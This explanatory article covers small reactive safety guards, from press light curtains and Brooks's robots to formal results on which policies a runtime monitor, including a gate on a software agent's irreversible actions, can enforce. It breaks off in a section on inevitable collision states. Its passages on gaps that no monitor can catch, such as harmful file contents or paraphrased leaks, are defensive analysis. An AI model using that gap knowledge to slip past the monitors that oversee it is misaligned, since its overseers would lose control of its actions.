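# What a Minimal Reactive Safety Layer Can and Cannot Bound

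## What a minimal reactive safety layer is

A minimal reactive safety layer, or guard, is a small component, separate from a machine's main controller, that senses a few signals and overrides the controller when those signals meet a fixed condition. Factory presses, robot arms, aircraft and household vacuum cleaners all have guards. The main controller is often too complicated for anyone to have verified it. The guard is meant to step in when the controller makes a mistake, or when a person turns up where the controller's designers didn't expect one.

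A mechanical power press, for example, stamps parts out of sheet metal. A clutch connects a turning flywheel to a crankshaft, the crankshaft drives a heavy slide down onto a die, and a brake stops the slide. Operators often place the metal by hand, so their hands repeatedly enter the space that the slide is about to fill. The guard is a light curtain across the front of that space.

The guard's sensor is a row of light beams with receivers opposite. The trigger, the condition that makes the guard act, is a broken beam while the slide is moving down. *Mechanical power presses*, a rule from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, allows the curtain to be inactive on the way up so that the operator can take out the finished part. The override works through the clutch. When a beam breaks, the control circuit cuts the power that keeps the clutch engaged, the clutch releases and the brake closes.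 OSHA requires a brake that needs outside power to stay open, so a power failure also stops the press.

The last part is the safe state, a condition that the guard can force and hold and in which the hazard can't hurt anyone. Here it is a slide at standstill, with a brake strong enough to hold it at any point of its travel. Holding the slide matters as much as stopping it, because an operator who leans right through the curtain may no longer be breaking any beam, and a press that restarted as soon as the beams cleared would catch them. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft of the new edition of the general international standard for machine design, therefore requires a deliberate restart from a control that nobody can reach from inside the danger area.

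Most of the terms here come from the same draft. Harm is physical injury or damage to health, and a hazard is a potential source of harm. The IEC, the international standards body for electrical engineering, defines a hazard in the same words. The moving slide is a hazard whether or not anyone is near it. Stopping it when a hand comes through the curtain is a safety function, which ISO defines as a function whose failure can immediately increase the risk.

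The European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines the term in much the same way. It also defines a safety component, which can be software and is typically not needed for the machine to run. This is a useful test of whether a guard is separate. A light curtain passes because the press stamps parts the same way without it.

ISO uses "guard" to mean a physical barrier, such as a screen or a cage, and calls a light curtain a "protective device". ISO's draft deals only with harm to people, but for software that can move money or delete files, harm must also include lost property and data.

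### Brooks's robots and the household vacuum cleaner

Robotics arrived at a similar component by another route. In the mid-1980s, most mobile robots ran a pipeline that read the sensors, built a map, made a plan, carried it out and drove the motors. Every stage had to work before the robot could do anything. Rodney Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, divided the control system into layers instead, each running from sensors to motors and adding a complete behaviour. The lowest layer avoids contact with objects, the next makes the robot wander, and the one above that directs it to distant places. Higher layers add further abilities, up to reasoning about how objects behave. Brooks called this a subsumption architecture. The MIT group built the lowest layer first, debugged it thoroughly and then never altered it.

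The first robot of this kind was Allen, which had a ring of twelve sonars. Brooks (1990) writes in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* that Allen's lowest layer had two parts. One treated every sonar echo as a repulsive force that weakened with the square of the distance, added up the forces and moved the robot away when the sum was large enough. The other was a reflex that halted the robot if it was moving forward and something lay right in front of it. The module behind the reflex only checked the sonar readings for an object dead ahead and sent a halt signal if it found one, whether or not the robot was moving.

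The subsumption architecture as a whole is in one respect the reverse of a guard, because its higher layers override the lower ones. When Allen wandered, the wandering layer replaced the avoidance command with its own heading, which already took the repulsive forces into account. The exception was the halt reflex, which ran "autonomously and unchanged" beneath everything that Brooks added. That reflex is the part of Allen that matches the light curtain.

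The robot hit nothing over several hours in a laboratory and a machine room. Brooks reports that the moving obstacles had "been careful to move slowly", which weakens this evidence. He also acknowledges that a fast enough object or a very cluttered room might still cause a collision.

A later pair of robots, the toy cars Tom and Jerry, used much simpler hardware. Each had four infrared sensors that gave one bit apiece, indicating whether something was close, and the three-layer program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. But the cars were so fast relative to the range of their sensors that a halt command alone wasn't enough, and Brooks and colleagues had to add active braking.

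The bumper and downward-facing cliff sensors of a robot vacuum cleaner are a commercial example of the same pattern. iRobot's (2015) specification for a programmable Roomba describes several levels of control for an outside program. In "Safe" mode, the program can drive the robot freely until the robot detects a cliff ahead or a wheel drops. Then all motors stop, and the robot switches to a mode in which the program can read the sensors but can't command the wheels. The specification doesn't list bumps among the conditions that stop the motors, presumably because a small robot is unlikely to hurt anyone by bumping into a chair leg.

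The program can also turn off the cliff and wheel-drop protections by sending a one-byte command that selects "Full" mode. The guard therefore protects the robot from a program's mistakes only as long as the program doesn't send that command.

### Why engineers keep it small

A minimal reactive safety layer has few inputs, little or no memory, a short program, and no model of the world. Having no model can be an advantage, because the layer can't act on an outdated map. Brooks argued that "the world is its own best model", since it is always up to date and complete in every detail, provided the robot senses it appropriately and often enough.

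The first benefit of a small guard is that people can check it completely. In the 1986 paper, Brooks found sixteen internal states more than sufficient for every module written so far. Suppose a guard has sixteen states and four one-bit sensors like those on Tom and Jerry. The sensors can produce 2⁴ = 16 readings, so there are 16 × 16 = 256 combinations of state and reading, and an engineer can check them all in an afternoon. If a ten-by-ten-pixel black-and-white camera image replaced the sensors, there would be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible readings, even before counting internal states. That is too many to test, so some other argument has to replace exhaustive testing. Standards such as IEC 61508 require that argument to be more rigorous when the risk is higher.

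The second benefit is speed. For a press with a light curtain, OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool* adds up the machine's worst-case stopping time, the response times of the control system, sensor and interface, and, where needed, an allowance for variation in the brake. A guard can't shorten the time heavy metal parts take to slow down, but a short program that does no planning can keep the guard's own share of the total close to zero.

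Independence probably matters most. An engineer can show that the slide stops before the hand arrives without knowing anything about the program that runs the press, so the argument still holds if the program is bad, new or not understood by anyone. Chemical plants rely on the same reasoning. *Understanding IPL Boundaries*, Dowell's paper on the independent protection layers of such plants, requires each layer to be independent of whatever started the accident and of the other layers. For the light curtain, OSHA also requires that a fault in the sensing system not prevent a stop, and that it block the next stroke until someone has repaired it.

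A guard with few inputs can't make fine distinctions. A sleeve, a falling scrap of metal and a hand all break the beam, and the press stops for each. Setting every limit very cautiously leads to extra stops, and people bypass safeguards that get in their way. ISO asks designers to keep interference with the work to a minimum for this reason.

### Four conditions

A guard can fail to bound a harm even when it has no faults and nobody has switched it off. Four conditions must hold for it to succeed.

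1. Someone foresaw the hazard. A guard's trigger is fixed in advance, so somebody had to think of the danger before choosing what to sense. ISO's draft makes the same point about risk reduction in general: identification comes first, and no measure can precede it.
2. The approach of the harm shows in a signal that the guard senses. A light curtain covers one opening, and OSHA requires physical barriers at every other way into the die.
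3. The signal comes early enough for the machine to reach the safe state before the harm occurs.
4. There is a safe state, and the guard can reach it from whatever the machine is doing at the time.

Dowell's rule for chemical plants nearly matches this list. A protection layer has to "Detect, Decide, Deflect" and be big, strong, fast and smart enough to prevent the consequence. The rule omits foresight only because Dowell starts from an accident scenario that an analyst has already written down. Foresight may be the hardest of the four to establish in practice, since no test of the guard will reveal a hazard that nobody listed.

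The remaining three closely match the reasons ISO gives for not relying on a light curtain, or any similar sensing device, alone. Two of those reasons are that the machine throws out material or broken parts, and that people need protection from noise, radiation or dust. In both cases the danger comes out through the beams, while the curtain is there to detect what goes in. A third reason is a stopping time that is erratic or too long, which removes the early warning. The last is a machine that can't stop partway through its cycle, which removes the safe state. For example, OSHA's rule bars light curtains from presses with full-revolution clutches because such a clutch, once engaged, carries the slide through the whole turn, even if the sensor detects a hand in the way.

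### One hazard that passes and three that fail

A hand entering an ordinary press with a part-revolution clutch, the kind that can disengage mid-stroke, meets every condition. The hazard is well known, the hand has to cross the light curtain's beams to reach the die, and the brake can stop the slide anywhere and hold it there. There is also enough time to stop the slide if the curtain is far enough from the die. OSHA calculates the minimum distance by multiplying the press's stopping time by an assumed hand speed of 63 inches (1.6 metres) per second. The curtain has to be more than 12.6 inches from the die if the slide takes 0.2 seconds to stop, and more than 25.2 inches if it takes 0.4 seconds. Somewhere beyond that, the operator can no longer comfortably feed the press by hand, so even this textbook case meets the conditions only within a range of speeds and masses.

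The noise of the same press can also damage hearing. No single stroke does this; the harm builds up through exposure. ISO's definitions allow for such harm and for hazardous events that last a long time. A microphone that stops the press above a set loudness will never act if every stroke stays just under the limit, and its reading will be the same in the twentieth year as on the first morning. The hazard is familiar and the safe state is easy to reach, but no momentary signal separates a harmless hour from a harmful one, because the harm depends on total exposure.

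In the next case, many machines cause the harm together. Imagine several thousand car chargers in one city, each with a guard that cuts the current above a safe level, and suppose they all start at eleven at night when electricity gets cheaper. Every charger stays within its limit, but their combined load makes the local grid fail, and no guard measures that total. It's also unclear whose job it was to foresee the problem. ISO's draft lets a designer treat a group of machines as one machine when they work together as an integral whole. That suits a production line, but nobody designs chargers from a dozen manufacturers in thousands of garages as a single system. Stopping isn't always harmless either, since the sudden drop in load could disturb the grid if all the chargers cut out at the same instant.

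The third kind of harm depends on what an act means. A hospital robot might hand a patient another patient's pills while keeping every force and distance within its limits. An office program might email a confidential file to someone who should never have had it, with a correct address and an attachment of ordinary size. Many people foresaw both mistakes, but the arm moves the same way with the right bottle, and a check on address and size gives the same result for a harmless file. Detecting either mistake requires facts about patients, files and permissions, which a guard without a model of the world lacks. There is also no safe state left once the email is sent.

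Each of these cases has a possible fix. A guard could keep a running total of noise, chargers could report their load to one another, and the robot could check the label on the bottle against a list of patients. But each fix gives the guard more memory, more inputs or part of a world model, and the guard was easy to check, fast and independent because it did without those. Proofs can partly establish how far a guard can grow before it loses these advantages, since there is a formal limit on what a monitor can enforce by watching and halting. The rest of the evidence comes from guards that people have built and used on real machines.

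## Proofs about what a monitor can enforce

The formal limit comes from computer security, where researchers call a guard on a running program a monitor. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider considered monitors that observe a program's steps one at a time and can respond only by halting the program before its next step. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way. A light curtain on a press works similarly, except that the press's slide takes time to stop.

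A monitor of this kind has access only to the program's steps so far. It can't analyse the program's code to work out what might come next, or determine what the program would have done with other inputs. These limits prevent it from enforcing some policies, however well it is built.

### Three conditions on an enforceable policy

Schneider models each run of a program as a finite or infinite sequence of steps, called an execution. The steps can be memory accesses, sent messages or anything else an observer can list in order, so they could also be the positions of a press slide. A policy is a rule that accepts or rejects the whole set of executions a program could produce.

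Let σ stand for an execution, σ[..i] for its first i steps, and OK(σ) for the test that the monitor applies. Any policy that the monitor can enforce must meet three conditions:

1. The policy judges each execution by itself. A program complies exactly when OK(σ) holds for every σ that it can produce. The monitor only ever observes one execution, so it has nothing to compare it with.
2. A bad beginning stays bad. If OK fails for a finite execution, it fails for every continuation of that execution. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't let a violation pass in the hope that later steps will put it right.
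3. Every bad execution goes bad at a definite step. If OK(σ) fails, then OK(σ[..i]) already fails for some i. Otherwise the monitor would have to wait forever before halting anything.

A policy that meets all three is a safety property, Leslie Lamport's term for a rule that no "bad thing" ever happens. In symbols, a set Γ of acceptable executions is a safety property if, for every execution σ,

σ ∉ Γ ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ

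where τ ranges over all possible continuations. In words, every unacceptable execution contains a point after which nothing that follows can make it acceptable. The definition follows directly from the conditions: a bad execution goes bad at some step i, and a bad beginning stays bad whatever τ comes next.

The formal term "safety property" is narrower than the everyday word "safety." It includes "The slide never moves down while a beam is broken" but not "The ventilator eventually restarts," even though the restart matters a great deal to the patient. However long the wait has been, the ventilator might still restart on the next step, so no finite wait violates the property.

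Several monitors running side by side enforce all of their policies at once, so engineers can add guards one at a time. A monitor that enforces a strict policy also enforces every looser policy that the strict one implies. A monitor that forbids everything therefore enforces every safety property. For example, a press that never runs can't injure anyone. In this framework, halting is always harmless because removing executions can't violate a safety property. That assumption is reasonable for a press, but halting an aircraft in flight creates a new danger.

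### No Send after FileRead

Schneider describes monitors as automata, simple machines that move between states as events arrive. The standard example uses two states to enforce a policy that a program may not send messages after it has read a file.

| Current state | FileRead | Send | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file read yet | Allow, and move to "file read" | Allow | Allow |
| File read | Allow | Halt the program | Allow |

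Suppose a program sends a message, reads a file, does a calculation and then tries to send another message. The automaton allows the first three steps and halts the program at the fourth. The two messages could be identical, so a monitor that checked each step by itself would have to treat them alike, but a monitor with one bit of memory can tell them apart.

"Send" is hard to define. Schneider warns that there may be many ways to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target", and the policy holds only if someone has found them all and included them in the definition. Writing to a folder that another program copies to the internet might be one. Missing one is like leaving a side of the press open while a light curtain covers the front, but such gaps are much harder to find in software.

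The program also must not be able to change the monitor's state. A Roomba does not meet this requirement, because an outside program can turn off its cliff protection by sending one byte.

### What a single run cannot reveal

The concern is that a program might leak the contents of a secret file, not that it sends messages after reading something harmless, such as a weather forecast. Schneider calls a policy against such leaks an information flow policy, and no halting monitor can enforce exactly that policy.

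Two programs might each read an employee's salary and send out a two-digit number. One always sends 17, and the other sends the last two digits of the salary. When the salary ends in 17, both programs take exactly the same steps, so a monitor that halts one must also halt the other, even though only the second leaks anything. Whether there is a leak depends on what the program would have sent if the salary had been different, and those executions never took place.

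Information flow therefore fails the condition that a policy judge each execution by itself, since it is a property of the whole set of executions. Removing some executions can even create a leak, because a secret and a message that vary independently across all possible executions may be correlated across those that remain.

Monitors described as preventing leaks enforce a stricter rule, such as "no Send after FileRead". That can be a sensible tradeoff, but it blocks many harmless messages.

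### A monitor cannot stop time

A policy that nobody may wait more than ten seconds for a shared resource, such as a printer, is a safety property, because once someone has waited too long, nothing that happens later can undo it. A halting monitor still can't enforce the policy, because time keeps passing after the program halts. Schneider uses this case to show that being a safety property is necessary for enforcement but not sufficient.

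Replacing "ten seconds" with "ten execution steps" makes the policy enforceable, since a halted program takes no more steps. But once the program is halted, the person at the printer waits forever, even though no one has violated the policy.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), turned this exception into a general condition. They divided events into those that a monitor can prevent, which they call controllable, and those that it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock. Two of their examples show the difference:

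- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units. The monitor observes the failure, counts ticks and blocks logins until enough time has passed. It can enforce this policy because a violation would have to be a login, which it controls.
- Every request must lead to a delivery within three time units. After a request and three ticks, the program still complies. The next event may be a fourth tick, which breaks the policy, and the monitor can't prevent it.

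Basin and colleagues proved that a policy is enforceable exactly when three conditions hold: every violation can be traced to a controllable event, an algorithm can decide which finite executions comply, and a program complies before it has done anything. Unlike the conditions from 2000, these are sufficient as well as necessary.

An algorithm can check whether a policy is enforceable if a finite-state automaton describes the policy, although the check may be slow for a large automaton. For policies that require a pushdown automaton, which has an unlimited stack as extra memory, no algorithm can decide this in every case. Another advantage of a small rule is therefore that engineers can find out whether it is enforceable before they build anything.

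The distinction between controlling and observing is still in use. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a formal treatment of when people can justifiably rely on AI systems, begins its account of safeguards with this distinction.

Extending this work to physical machines is an inference, but a fairly safe one. A guard can't stop momentum, just as it can't stop time. Once the slide is moving, its next position is an event that the light curtain's circuit can't prevent, because the circuit only controls the power to the clutch. The guard therefore can't enforce "the slide never hits a hand" at the moment of contact. It has to enforce a stricter rule earlier, such as "the clutch never stays engaged after a beam breaks".

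The stricter rule implies the one people care about only if the slide always stops before the hand arrives. OSHA's minimum distance for the curtain ensures this by assuming a maximum hand speed. In Basin and colleagues' framework, this assumption belongs in the trace universe, the set of executions that can happen. A faster hand lies outside that set, so the proof doesn't cover it.

The more recent *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) deals directly with moving machines, treating them as systems that combine digital control and continuous motion. It calls a property non-enforceable if no action is available when the monitor needs one to prevent a violation. The monitor also has to calculate how the physical state will change over time, so the method works only for types of model where an algorithm can do that. This is a significant requirement for a guard whose main attraction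 was that it had no model.

### Holding actions back

Many real monitors can do more than halt a program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied what they call edit automata, which are monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert actions of their own.

One of their examples is a policy requiring any program that takes an action to eventually record an audit entry. This isn't a safety property, because the program can always comply later, but an edit automaton can still enforce it. The automaton intercepts and queues each action while making it appear to the program that the action has gone through. It releases the queued actions in order when the program records the audit entry, and releases nothing if the program never does. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

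Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce a class of policies they call infinite renewal properties, provided that doing nothing complies and an algorithm can check each finite execution. Under such a policy, an endless execution is acceptable exactly when it complies at infinitely many points, so it may break the rule temporarily as long as it keeps returning to compliance. The class includes every safety property and many other properties.

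The method depends on nobody outside noticing the delay. A monitor can't simulate sending an email and then use the program's response to the reply to decide whether to send it, because no reply will come until the email is sent. The method also has trouble with actions whose effect depends on when they happen. Most robot actions probably fall into one of these groups, since a controller that orders an arm to move will soon read from its sensors that the arm hasn't moved.

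Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, brought these results into one framework by sorting actions according to whether the monitor can insert them, suppress them, do both or only observe them. Giving the monitor more power over any action never reduces the set of policies it can enforce. If it can only observe, the only policy it can enforce is one that nothing could violate. Even the policy "No Send after FileRead" requires a monitor that can block sends.

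Edit automata lose most of their extra power when actions are irreversible. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) proves that a gate in front of a software agent's irreversible actions can enforce only safety properties, and only those for which an algorithm can recognise the compliant beginnings of runs.

### Rushby's kernels and a traffic light

Safety engineers had reached part of this conclusion earlier by informal argument. Secure computers often have a kernel, a small component that guarantees the security of the whole system. In *Kernels for Safety?*, Rushby (1989) asked whether a kernel could guarantee other kinds of safety too. He concluded that it can rule out certain "faults of commission", in which the system does something it shouldn't, but not failures to do something necessary.

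*A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control* (Ammann, 1994) reduces Rushby's argument to two conditions. The kernel must control everything the safety rule mentions, and nothing the rest of the software does may break the rule. In symbols, the second condition is ∀α ∈ op*: P(α), meaning that the rule P holds after every sequence α of operations. The first condition anticipates the later distinction between controlling and observing. Schneider agreed with Rushby that kernels can enforce safety properties but not guarantees that something good will eventually happen. However, he pointed out that Rushby's argument was informal and tied to the operations of a kernel.

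Ammann's traffic light shows the benefits and drawbacks of placing a guard further from the controller. Traffic lights already had a separate hardware device that monitored the actual signals and switched the intersection to flashing lights if, for example, two conflicting directions got green together. It also checked the time between the end of one green and the start of a conflicting one, but only against a fixed minimum of 2.6 seconds. This minimum had to be low because the same number had to suit every intersection.

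Suppose a traffic engineer specifies four seconds of yellow and then two seconds with all conflicting lights red, for a safe interval of six seconds. If faulty software allows only five, the external device accepts it, but a kernel inside the controller has the engineer's settings and can refuse the change. Only the external device will detect a short circuit that lights two greens at once while the software is issuing correct commands. Ammann recommended having both. The paper is a feasibility study with a formal specification and a sketch of the code, so it offers no evidence about how such a kernel performs on the street.

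### When no algorithm can recognise the harm

All of these monitors need a way to tell whether the next step is forbidden. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (November 2026), Amer, Kinczel and Long examine what happens when there isn't one. They call a monitor exact if it stops every forbidden sequence of actions and lets every permitted sequence run. They prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if the set of forbidden sequences is decidable, meaning that one algorithm can correctly determine whether any given sequence is in the set.

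The proof is short. Running an exact monitor on each successive prefix of a sequence decides whether the sequence is permitted. Conversely, an algorithm that recognises the forbidden sequences can serve as an exact monitor. The 2012 theorem of Basin and colleagues already includes a version of the condition. The more useful contribution is an analysis of which harms satisfy it.

A monitor can prevent a harm that consists of a particular action, such as deleting a database. It compares each action with a list of forbidden ones and stops the program just before the deletion. This works even though no algorithm can read an arbitrary program and always tell whether it will ever delete the database. Checking actions as the program attempts them is easier than predicting them from its code. Like a light curtain, the monitor is useful because it works independently of the system it guards.

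A monitor can't always recognize harm that lies in the content of an ordinary action. For example, a program might write a file containing another program that deletes the database when someone runs it. To judge whether writing the file is harmful, the monitor has to predict what the new program will do, and no algorithm can do that in every case. A monitor that blocks all the harmful files will also block infinitely many harmless ones, while one that allows all the harmless files will let infinitely many harmful ones through. Amer and colleagues point out that if a monitor also watches the computer where the file will run, it can let the file through and stop the deletion when the new program attempts it.

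Undecidability is easy to overstate. Any real system produces outputs of limited length, so there are only finitely many forbidden ones, and an exact guard could in principle look them up in a table. But the table would be too large to build, because with 100 possible characters there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 characters. The result about harmful messages also assumes a recipient who carries out every encoded instruction exactly, with unlimited time and memory. Amer and colleagues write that it "is not a theorem about persuasion".

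### Sensor error, cost and probability

The theorems assume that the events reaching the monitor are the events that happened. Schneider lists this assumption as a requirement that the input be correct and complete. In software, careful programming can be enough to meet it, but a light curtain's lenses get dirty, and a robot's camera may not detect a person in a dark coat. None of these theorems gives the probability that a sensor misses a hand or the distance that would compensate for the miss.

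They also leave out cost, including the extra stops that tempt people to bypass a guard.

Finally, the proofs divide policies into enforceable and unenforceable, while most engineering decisions depend on how often something fails. Amer and colleagues show that, for any fixed probability distribution of outputs, there is a guard that blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks permitted outputs as rarely as desired, even if the policy is undecidable. But the theorem doesn't provide a general way to build that guard, and a low average error rate gives little assurance when an attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose one use in a thousand comes from an attacker, half of the attacks get through and each success costs at least $10,000. The expected loss is then at least $5 per use, whatever the error rate in ordinary traffic.

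### Noise, chargers and confidential files

The harms that defeated a simple guard earlier can now be sorted by what a monitor would need.

Hearing damage from a noisy press builds up slowly, but "total exposure this year never exceeds the limit" is a safety property because later quiet doesn't lower the total. A monitor can enforce it by adding up the noise and blocking any stroke that would push the total over the limit. Schneider notes that some safety properties, such as one that depends on an exact running sum, require unbounded memory. A cap needs only a fixed amount because the count can stop at the limit. If the annual limit is 1,000 units, the monitor needs 1,001 states, which fit in ten bits. A monitor without memory could enforce the cap only by setting the permitted loudness so low that even nonstop work would stay within the annual limit.

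The car chargers lack information about one another. Suppose 4,000 chargers share 8 megawatts of spare grid capacity and each can draw 7 kilowatts. A monitor that received every reading and could cut off any charger could keep the combined load below 8 megawatts. A charger that measures only its own current gets the same reading whether its neighbours are idle or busy, so it has to act the same way in both cases. The chargers could still keep the total below 8 megawatts if each stayed below 2 kilowatts. But on a night when only 1,000 cars need charging, this rule would limit them to less than a third of full power, even though the grid could supply all of them at full power.

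A monitor can prevent a harm that depends on meaning if something can compute that meaning in time. Checking the hospital robot's bottle against a list is a lookup, so an exact monitor exists if the robot has a scanner and the list is up to date. An office program can likewise check an email address against the people allowed to see the attached file. Both checks are mathematically simple, but they depend on records that somebody has to keep correct. An email that paraphrases the confidential file is much harder to check, because there may be no matching text to look up, and whether it leaks anything depends on what the program would have written without the file. A halting monitor can guarantee preventing that leak only by enforcing a stricter rule, such as No Send after FileRead, which would make the office program much less useful because it couldn't send email after opening a document.

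## Safety distance formulas and the limits of reacting in time

OSHA's minimum distance for a light curtain is stopping time multiplied by hand speed. The international formulas add allowances for what the sensor misses, and the newer ones also cover machines that move towards the person.

### A fixed distance for a fixed machine

ISO 13855 is the international standard for positioning light curtains, pressure-sensitive mats and similar safeguards. Its 2010 edition uses the formula

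S = K T + C

S is the separation distance, the smallest gap between the sensor's detection zone and the hazard that lets the machine stop before anyone reaches the hazard. K is the speed at which a person approaches. T is the time from the sensor's reaction until the machine is safe. C is the intrusion distance, or how far part of the body can get past the sensor before the sensor reacts. For example, fingers can slip between two beams before the hand breaks one.

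The 2024 edition has a longer version:

S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

ISO now calls the intrusion distance the "reaching distance" and gives it the symbol DDS. Z adds distance for factors specific to the application, such as measurement error or a brake that loses torque. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a manufacturer of safety equipment, gives K as 2,000 millimetres per second for arms and hands and 1,600 for walking. If the higher speed gives a distance above 500 millimetres, the designer may recalculate with the lower speed, but the result must be at least 500 millimetres. T includes the response time of the safety circuit, the time the machine takes to stop and a tolerance. Designers who measure T must use the longest of ten measurements.

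Suppose a press's safety circuit responds in 0.05 seconds, the slide takes 0.17 seconds to stop and the tolerance is 0.03 seconds, so T is 0.25 seconds. Suppose also that DDS is 120 millimetres and Z is 30 millimetres. The first calculation gives 2,000 × 0.25 + 120 + 30 = 650 millimetres. This is more than 500 millimetres, so the designer can use the walking speed instead and get 1,600 × 0.25 + 120 + 30 = 550 millimetres. Under OSHA's formula, which has no allowances, the same curtain would be 400 millimetres from the die.

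This arithmetic happens before the press runs, so the guard calculates nothing, and an inspector can check the result with a timer and a tape measure. The weakness is that the constants can go out of date. If wear adds a tenth of a second to the stopping time, the required distance grows by 160 millimetres, but the curtain stays where it was and works as before.

Both editions leave out people who run, jump or fall towards the machine. ISO describes its speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience" and notes that other kinds of approach can be faster. Someone running at 4 metres per second would cover a metre in the quarter of a second that the example press takes to stop, and would reach the die while the slide was still moving. The 2024 edition applies only to people aged 14 and over, and doesn't cover ejected material, radiation, electric arcs, heat, noise, fumes or gases,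 or the risk that part of the machine breaks or falls.

### When the machine moves too

A press slide always comes down in the same place, but a robot arm can reach towards a person who is walking towards it. Speed and separation monitoring is a safety function that slows or stops the robot so that the gap between them always leaves enough room to stop. ISO first published detailed rules for it in 2016 in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the current edition of the standard for robot installations (ISO 10218-2), absorbed most of that specification. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the documents in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* and found that the distance formulas are now in a normative annex, so anyone who claims to comply must follow them. The 2025 robot standard still cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, which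 ISO had replaced three months earlier, so both versions of the fixed formula remain in use.

Podgorelec, Uran and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot*, write the required distance as a sum of six terms:

S = SH + SR + SS + C + ZR + ZD

The table shows what each term covers for a person walking at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to brake.

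| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SH | The person's travel until the robot is at standstill | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.80 m |
| SR | The robot's travel before it begins to brake | 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 m |
| SS | The robot's travel while braking | 0.30 m |
| C + ZR + ZD | Intrusion allowance, plus uncertainty about the positions of the robot and the person | 0.30 m |
| S | Required distance | 1.55 m |

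The person's movement accounts for more than half of the total distance. The person keeps walking while the robot brakes, so a longer stopping time increases the distance each of them travels.

The products in the table are correct only if the speeds stay constant. The general form uses integrals. If the guard acts at time 0, the robot reacts for r seconds and then brakes for b seconds, then

S = ∫₀ʳ⁺ᵇ h(t) dt + ∫₀ʳ v(t) dt + ∫ᵣʳ⁺ᵇ v(t) dt + C + ZR + ZD

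where h is the person's speed towards the robot and v is the robot's speed towards the person. All three integrals cover time that hasn't happened yet. A sensor can measure h(0), but the guard needs h for the next half second, so its designer has to choose between an upper bound and a forecast.

The required distance also increases with the robot's speed. At 3 metres per second with the same brakes, the robot travels 0.3 metres before braking, then needs 0.8 seconds and 1.2 metres to stop. Meanwhile, the person covers 1.44 metres, and the required distance rises from 1.55 to 3.24 metres. A heavier load can also increase the distance. If it halves the deceleration at the original speed, the required distance becomes 2.49 metres.

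A controller can also use the formula in reverse, to find the highest safe speed for the present gap. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give this limit as

v = √(h² + (a r)² − 2a(C − d)) − a r − h

where d is the gap, a is the robot's deceleration, h is now a constant approach speed and C includes all the allowances. With their settings (1.6 metres per second for the person, 2.5 metres per second squared for braking, 0.15 seconds for reaction and 0.25 metres for C), the robot may move at 1.41 metres per second when the person is 2 metres away and at 0.56 when the gap is 1 metre. At 0.49 metres it must already be at rest.

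Many cells need even less calculation. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes such cells, in which a laser scanner monitors two zones. The robot runs at full speed while the outer zone is clear, slows down proportionally as someone comes closer, and stops when they enter the inner zone.

The main alternative is to let the robot touch people but limit the force. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) expresses this force limit as a cap on the robot's speed, which depends on the moving masses and how much force a given part of the human body can take. The robot doesn't need to detect anyone in advance, but it has to be slow or light.

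### How sensing range limits speed

The same reasoning applies to any machine that relies on braking. Suppose a vehicle is moving at speed v towards a fixed obstacle, reacts after t seconds and then brakes with constant deceleration a. It travels v t before the brakes act. Braking then takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). If the sensors detect obstacles at range R, the vehicle can stop in time only if

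v t + v²/(2a) ≤ R

Solving this for v gives the highest safe speed:

v = −a t + √(a² t² + 2 a R)

This is the robot formula with the person standing still and no allowances. With a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, a sensing range of 5 metres permits a speed of about 4.1 metres per second, and a range of 10 metres permits about 5.9. Because braking distance grows with the square of speed, the vehicle would need to detect obstacles more than 18 metres away to travel twice as fast as it could with the 5-metre range.

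A quicker guard would raise the safe speed very little. Even if it reacted instantly, the 5-metre sensor would permit only about 4.5 metres per second, because the machine needs nearly all of that distance to brake. As the machine speeds up, a small guard's fast response therefore matters less and the brakes matter more, as they did for Brooks's toy cars.

Moving obstacles lower the safe speed further. If a person walks towards the vehicle at 1.6 metres per second, the 5-metre range permits about 2.8 metres per second instead of 4.1. This limit ensures only that the vehicle is at rest when they meet. To avoid contact, the vehicle might have to back away. *A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (Fraichard, 2007) shows that avoiding contact requires a distance of (v + u)²/(2a), where u is the obstacle's speed. Leaving out reaction time, a vehicle at 4 metres per second needs 4 metres to stop for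 a wall, 7.2 metres to be at rest when the walker arrives, and 7.84 metres to avoid contact with a walker who never stops.

Robot standards settle for the middle figure, with good reason. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* starts from the fact that nobody can generally guarantee that a robot with limited vision will never collide, because something could always approach from outside its view. The paper aims instead for "passive motion safety", meaning that the robot is at rest if a collision happens. A person who walks into a stationary arm probably gets a bruise, but the guarantee is weaker than it sounds because a vehicle stopped in the path of a truck isn't safe.

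### Collisions that nothing can prevent

Thierry Fraichard and Hajime Asama named the underlying problem in *Inevitable collision states*. A machine is in an inevitable collision state if it will eventually collide with something whatever it does next, even if it isn't touching anything yet.

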